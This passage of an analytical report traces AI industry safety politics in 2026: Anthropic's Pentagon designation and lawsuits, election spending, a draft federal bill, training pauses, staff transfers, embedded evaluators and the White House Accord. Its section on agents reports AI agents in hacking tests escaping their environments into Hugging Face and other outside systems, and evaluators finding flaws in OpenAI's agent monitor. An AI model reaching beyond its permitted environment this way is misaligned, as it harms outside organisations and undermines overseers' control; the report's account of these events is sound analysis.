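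OpenAI closed its superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI readiness team that October, both before the presidential election. Trump's return could have caused these closures only if OpenAI anticipated it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration, so competition increased just as the government changed. The pledges that companies loosened in 2025 could be a response to either.

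Some of the people behind the frameworks had expected them to depend on politics. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about Anthropic's rewritten policy, describes one of the original aims as testing safety practices that governments could later require. If politicians wanted to reduce AI risk, they could make the voluntary practices a minimum standard in law. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for stalling regulation and so creating the race that they now use as an excuse, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which relays an Axios interview.

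### The Pentagon's demand

A year later, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over weapons and surveillance, the same two subjects on which Google had given way. Anthropic was willing to do military work. It launched a version of Claude for national security customers in June 2025 and won a Defense Department contract the next month. According to Fudan University, the contract made Claude the first frontier model allowed on classified American networks. But Anthropic ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that work with no human control.

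The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This position could overlap a good deal with Anthropic's in practice, because some kinds of surveillance are already illegal. But under the Pentagon's wording, Anthropic would have no say over a use that Congress or government lawyers later found lawful.

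Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and he signed the formal determination on 3 March. The designation lets the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. The direct loss was small, but the designation could drive away the many businesses that use Claude and sell to the Pentagon.

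Refusing also brought some benefits. Claude's app went to the top of Apple's download chart within days, according to Atlas Daily, and Anthropic's sales to businesses kept growing. But the risk a company accepts is a better measure of its commitment than the losses it later suffers, and when Anthropic refused, it knew that Hegseth was threatening it and couldn't have known how customers would react.

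Rivals took the business. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's wording, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's contract allowed all lawful purposes, although the company said that it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that its technical safeguards and existing law would enforce these limits. After criticism from the public and its own staff, it added clearer wording on surveillance. The race model predicts roughly this outcome, in which a careful company loses a sale to less demanding ones. But OpenAI felt it had to claim much the same limits, so it was under pressure to keep them as well as to loosen them.

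The refusal is weak evidence about safety teams, because Anthropic's leaders made it and it concerned uses that have little to do with the company's frontier safety framework. They published the weaker version of that framework on 24 February, three days before Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic says the two were unrelated. Control Plane Labs, a blog, recommends believing the company but notes that the timing was convenient. A link seems unlikely, because the Pentagon was asking for freedom to use Claude, while the promise to pause concerned training. It would also be odd for Anthropic to weaken the framework to appease the government while refusing its request.

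### The litigation so far

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
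| Result | Designation invalid and unconstitutional | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government only had to win once to make Claude risky for contractors. The appeals judges accepted fairly thin evidence as reasonable grounds for the designation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer some researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation.

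The courts' disagreement over motive matters for other companies too. If the California judge is right, the government punishes companies for what they say about AI, which gives executives a reason to keep quiet about catastrophic risk. The appeals judges' view implies that companies can discuss such risks safely and put themselves in danger only by limiting military use. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the appeals court found no connection between the designation and Anthropic's safety advocacy.

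Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk reports that 17 former national security officials supported Anthropic on 20 October, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it. They warned that no company could promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

A think tank allied with Trump argued the opposite in November, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Whatever the motive for the designation, a company's public warnings can be used against it in court. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected it to do so because it had reversed rulings that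 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Money in the November elections

Companies and their leaders also spent money to change the government. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes its aim as discouraging politicians from regulating AI. Public First, which Anthropic and Dario Amodei help fund, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results soon after the vote.

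| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own figures |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost in June | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future has a much higher win rate, 85% against 59%, but it supported many candidates in safe seats, and many of those had hardly any record on AI. If, for illustration, 36 of its 48 candidates were certain to win anyway, only five of the other 12 won. Its most expensive victory also seems to have gained it little, since Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, Hashim and Irwin report. The committee even spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act.

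Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that both committees mostly avoided directly supporting candidates in the general election. Neither can therefore claim much credit for the national result.

Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) names opposition to data centres as a factor in important races. Two-thirds of voters told an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Politicians will probably respond to that, but voters angry about a data centre's electricity use aren't asking for more research on whether models deceive their developers. If Congress responds to these voters, companies may have to hire more people to deal with local planning and jobs before they hire anyone to work on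 catastrophic risk.

Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, according to Hashim and Irwin. Miller and colleagues report that he and his wife still gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns.

Anthropic's financial support for Public First is consistent with two explanations. One is that Anthropic wants binding rules, as it claims, since under the race model a careful company needs rules that restrain its rivals. The less flattering one is that it favours rules it already meets because they raise its competitors' costs. A better test is the law Anthropic would write for itself, and people outside the company got to read a draft in the autumn of 2026.

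### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Wiblin describes how the bill would have let the federal government stop a dangerous training run:

1. The commerce secretary personally approves a detailed case and takes it to one federal court in Washington.
2. The government shows that the risk is imminent, and explains how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm.
3. It proves that no milder measure would work, to a judge who owes its experts no deference.
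4. If it wins, the order expires after 45 days, and it has to prove the whole case again to renew it.

Keeping a model switched off for a year would have taken nine successful cases. Wiblin was unsure whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would count as imminent. The draft would also have overridden most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. A clause mentioning the states' power to halt a dangerous model wasn't properly connected to the rest of the text, so the states would have kept that power under the draft as written, but Wiblin thought the drafters meant to remove it.

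Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and blamed communication. Wiblin, though a critic, gives what may be the strongest argument for the bill, which is that officials who had already tried to exclude Anthropic from government work could use a broad power to stop training to extract political favours, while ignoring companies they liked. After the supply-chain designation, a company would have good reason to want a judge involved and a high standard of proof.

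That argument is a reason to limit federal officials, but not to take powers away from states. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, so that a judge would still decide them but they wouldn't depend on one cabinet member. Anthropic's promised rewrite at first offered states little of the power Wiblin cared about most.

On 30 November Amodei published principles for legislation that went much further than the draft. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block a release, or even training and internal use, if they found the risks unacceptable. Amodei also opposed broad limits on state laws, Mowshowitz reports. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who thought slowing down was not enough and wanted to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei's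 proposal is only an outline, so whether Anthropic has changed its position depends on the text it next gives to Congress.

### Agents that reached outside systems

The accidents came before the election and the draft bill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI and other companies then admitted to similar events, including one involving an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic's models had reached external organisations during tests in which the company deliberately switched off their usual cyber safeguards.

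Nobody had asked the models to attack these targets, but in several cases people had made ordinary mistakes, such as setting up a test environment badly. Whether these events count as loss of control or as poor security therefore depends on which failure seems more important. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he alleged 80 incidents of "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. But a company will find more incidents if it investigates its own agents thoroughly.

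The accidents revealed a gap in how companies test their models, because outside testers usually see a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations and so had an interest in making this argument, but the timing of the attack supports it.

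### Pauses and transferred staff

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, according to its own *Path to Astra*. In late September, after more incidents, it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. Despite these pauses, it had two new models on the market by 19 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Mowshowitz noted.

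Anthropic also paused some training. It transferred about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, assigned pretraining researchers to work on safeguards, and stopped developing new product features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work.

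Adding the 150 engineers to the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic in March, a count that was probably low, would more than double the total. That would be misleading, because reliability and privacy work mostly protects customers and because Anthropic planned to send the engineers back. Anyone who counted them as safety staff in September and counted again in the spring might report a collapse in safety staffing when the engineers had only finished the job and gone back.

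The criteria for returning are still encouraging because they tied the transfer to results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed slowdowns outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

Anthropic announced a second transfer with Amodei's November essay. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Mathur reports that the first people moved came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models for users). Moving people from that work to safety changes the balance between safety and capability more than hiring the same number does. If a company has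 500 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers, hiring 100 more for safety changes the ratio from 5:1 to 2.5:1, while transferring 100 changes it to 2:1.

The company also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and Anthropic's lead may well have been smaller. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's best model three points ahead of OpenAI's on one capability index and level with it on another.

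Critics still suspected self-interest. In September, Karpf (2026) had observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the call to slow down came from a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives made the dangers worse, and concluded that nobody should trust the industry to set its own pace.

Anthropic had gone public by the end of November, and it announced the delay 11 days after its debut, when its value had dropped from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to the same stage of training, also to protect weights. The two are probably the same delay. If so, Anthropic made the decision while it was still private, and the announcement shows only that its new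 shareholders hadn't reversed it.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators access similar to their employees'. A small version of this already existed at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher examining the system that monitors the company's agents from 21 July to 11 August. They found several weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

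| | July and August 2026 | Agreements of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR and Redwood | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Length | Three weeks | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Models, training data and approved staff, within an agreed scope |
| What the public learns | A broad summary, with no right to reveal what OpenAI cut | Apollo may report cuts and explain how they limit its conclusions |

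The right to explain cuts is an improvement because it makes readers less likely to mistake silence for a clean result. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may talk to and can withhold information for security, commercial or technical reasons.

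The subjects are narrow too. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but will instead examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce can't publish its findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a second assessment, planned for 2027, should cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

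Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, watched auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access. Altman had already promised access like an employee's, so Balesni says he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He is in dispute with the company, but the published terms support his complaint. OpenAI has a reasonable case for limiting access at first, because outside staff could take its secrets to rivals. Its plans for longer engagements would be easier to judge if it set a date for full access.

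Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, so both companies have partly kept a promise less than three months old. Comparing how well they have kept it would require the evaluators' own accounts of what Anthropic let them see.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump had revoked Biden's order, but he was now asking companies for much the same kind of promise that Biden had obtained in 2023. The accidents had happened since he revoked the order, but there had been no presidential election.

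OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the Accord, and didn't mention Altman's promise. The Accord calls only for independent assessments of safety controls, which are easier to provide than employee-like access. Mowshowitz saw OpenAI's decision to cite the Accord instead of the promise as a retreat. An agreement that raises the minimum standard for careless companies can also give other companies an excuse to do less than they promised. Meta and xAI had made no comparable promise, so the Accord's terms were new for them.

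### What the order of events can separate

The most useful evidence about causes in 2026 is the order in which things happened.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic announces its confidential filing for a share sale |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; Anthropic discloses its own incidents |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training; Anthropic moves about 150 engineers |
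| 12 September | Amodei and Altman promise embedded evaluators |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win control of Congress |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its training delay and a second staff transfer |

The August pauses came before the Accord and the election, so neither can have caused them. The federal government also still opposed regulation that summer, so its policy gave companies little reason to pause. The embedded evaluators also predate the Accord, first as a pilot and then as a promise. At most, the Accord affected the terms OpenAI settled for.

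Anthropic's share sale isn't needed to explain the pauses either, since OpenAI paused at about the same time and the sale it was preparing was much further off. Anthropic's sale could still have affected the details. A company about to face investors has a strong reason to show that it has fixed its security, as do lawyers reviewing its prospectus to insist that it disclose what went wrong. Both motives would push Anthropic towards caution before the sale and might weaken afterwards.

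More capable models can make companies more cautious even without an accident. In the spring of 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. But no frontier company is known to have transferred large numbers of product engineers that spring, and in February Anthropic had loosened its promise to pause. The large changes in staff and training came only after the accidents, at the two companies whose agents were responsible, which is fairly good evidence that the accidents mattered.

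A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the accidents from the effect of greater capabilities, since weaker models could not have carried out the attacks. Amodei cited both the accidents and capabilities as reasons for wanting to slow down. A better comparison would be with a company that had equally capable models and no accident. Google comes closest on capability, with a November model that scored one point below OpenAI's best on the same index, but it competes for the same staff and had read the same reports about Hugging Face. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models that month.

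From September onwards, the effects of accidents also can't be separated from those of politics. The attack frightened voters, executives, employees and the White House within the same few weeks, and each group then put pressure on the others. Amodei's change of position on state laws can't be attributed to a single cause either. It followed public criticism of the draft bill and an election that weakened Trump's party, and the company no longer had a share sale to protect.
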